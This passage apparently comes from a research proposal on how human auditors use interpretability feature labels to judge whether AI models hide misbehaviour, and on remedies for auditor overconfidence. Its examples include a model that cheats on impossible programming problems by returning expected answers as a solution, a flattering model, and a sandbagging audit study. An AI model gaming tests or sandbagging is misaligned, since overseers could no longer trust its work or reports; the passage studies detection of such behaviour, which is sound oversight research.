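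With 20 features and a 30-second delay for each, an auditor would spend 10 of the 30 minutes waiting. It would be faster to show all the labels from the start and require the auditor's own description only for features the verdict relies on. But by then the auditor has already read the label, which may defeat the purpose.

#### Offering rival labels

Doctors sometimes have to consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists this practice among techniques for interrupting snap judgements. A tool could do something similar by showing auditors two labels that both fit a feature's strongest examples. For the secrecy feature on Neuronpedia, these might be "hiding information" and "journalism about secrets". The auditor would have to read weaker examples to choose between them.

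If auditors see two labels for a feature and both are wrong, they may become more confident because they feel they have weighed the alternatives. Researchers should include some features for which neither label is right and check whether auditors reject both.

#### Writing a prediction first

Auditors could also write down a test before giving a verdict, then run it. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model cheats on programming problems might predict that, given an impossible problem, it will return the expected answers and present them as a solution, while a model that doesn't cheat will report that it can't solve the problem.

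This remedy seems the most promising because it gives the auditor new evidence about the model's behaviour. Trying to explain something can also make people feel they understand it less well, so writing a prediction might reduce confidence even without a test. To separate the two effects, researchers could have some auditors write a prediction without running the test. The main danger is that auditors will make weak predictions, which would also hold for a clean model. For example, an auditor who predicts that a flattering model will be polite will probably be right, but a clean model would probably be polite too. The form should therefore include a question about what a clean model would do, as in the programming example.

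#### Judging the remedies

A remedy that made everyone 12 points less confident would bring the auditors' confidence in the worked example back to 72%, leaving 2 points of overconfidence. A company could get the same result by subtracting 12 from every rating. To be worth an auditor's time, a remedy should do better than subtraction, either by improving discrimination or by lowering confidence mainly in wrong verdicts. In the example, it would have to raise *d*′ above 1.05 or bring the Brier score below 0.210.

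A study shouldn't rely on auditors' opinions to decide whether a remedy works. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted and liked the tool more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, and the designs that reduced overreliance most got the least favourable ratings. On the strictest measure, which also required participants to choose the best replacement ingredient, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong. Professional model auditors may be more likely to enjoy such thinking than the average online participant.

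### Teams and follow-up tests

Companies don't normally rely on one person who has looked at a model for 30 minutes. A team can discuss a suspicious label, run more tests and drop the suspicion if the tests don't support it. An experiment on individuals therefore can't estimate how often a company's final verdict is wrong, and it may exaggerate the harm from misleading labels that a team would catch with more tests.

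Labels can still affect the result, because individual judgements determine what a team tests and when it stops. Colleagues who read the same labels may also make the same mistakes. If three auditors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If misleading labels make them all err on the same cases, the vote is right only 70% of the time, but their agreement may make them more confident. Adding people and tests doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that its team at first flagged every clean model they examined, but says that a single team can't show how often such errors occur.

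The study could measure the effect of teamwork by adding a second stage. After giving their individual verdicts, auditors with the same version of the tool would form teams of three, run a fixed number of further tests on each model, and agree on a verdict and a confidence rating. If the overconfidence disappears, labels slow teams down somewhat but do little lasting harm. If it remains, follow-up tests aren't an adequate safeguard. With 52 auditors per version, the study would have only 17 teams per version, enough to detect a difference in overconfidence of about 20 points but not one of 12. Researchers who care most about team verdicts would need roughly three times as many auditors.
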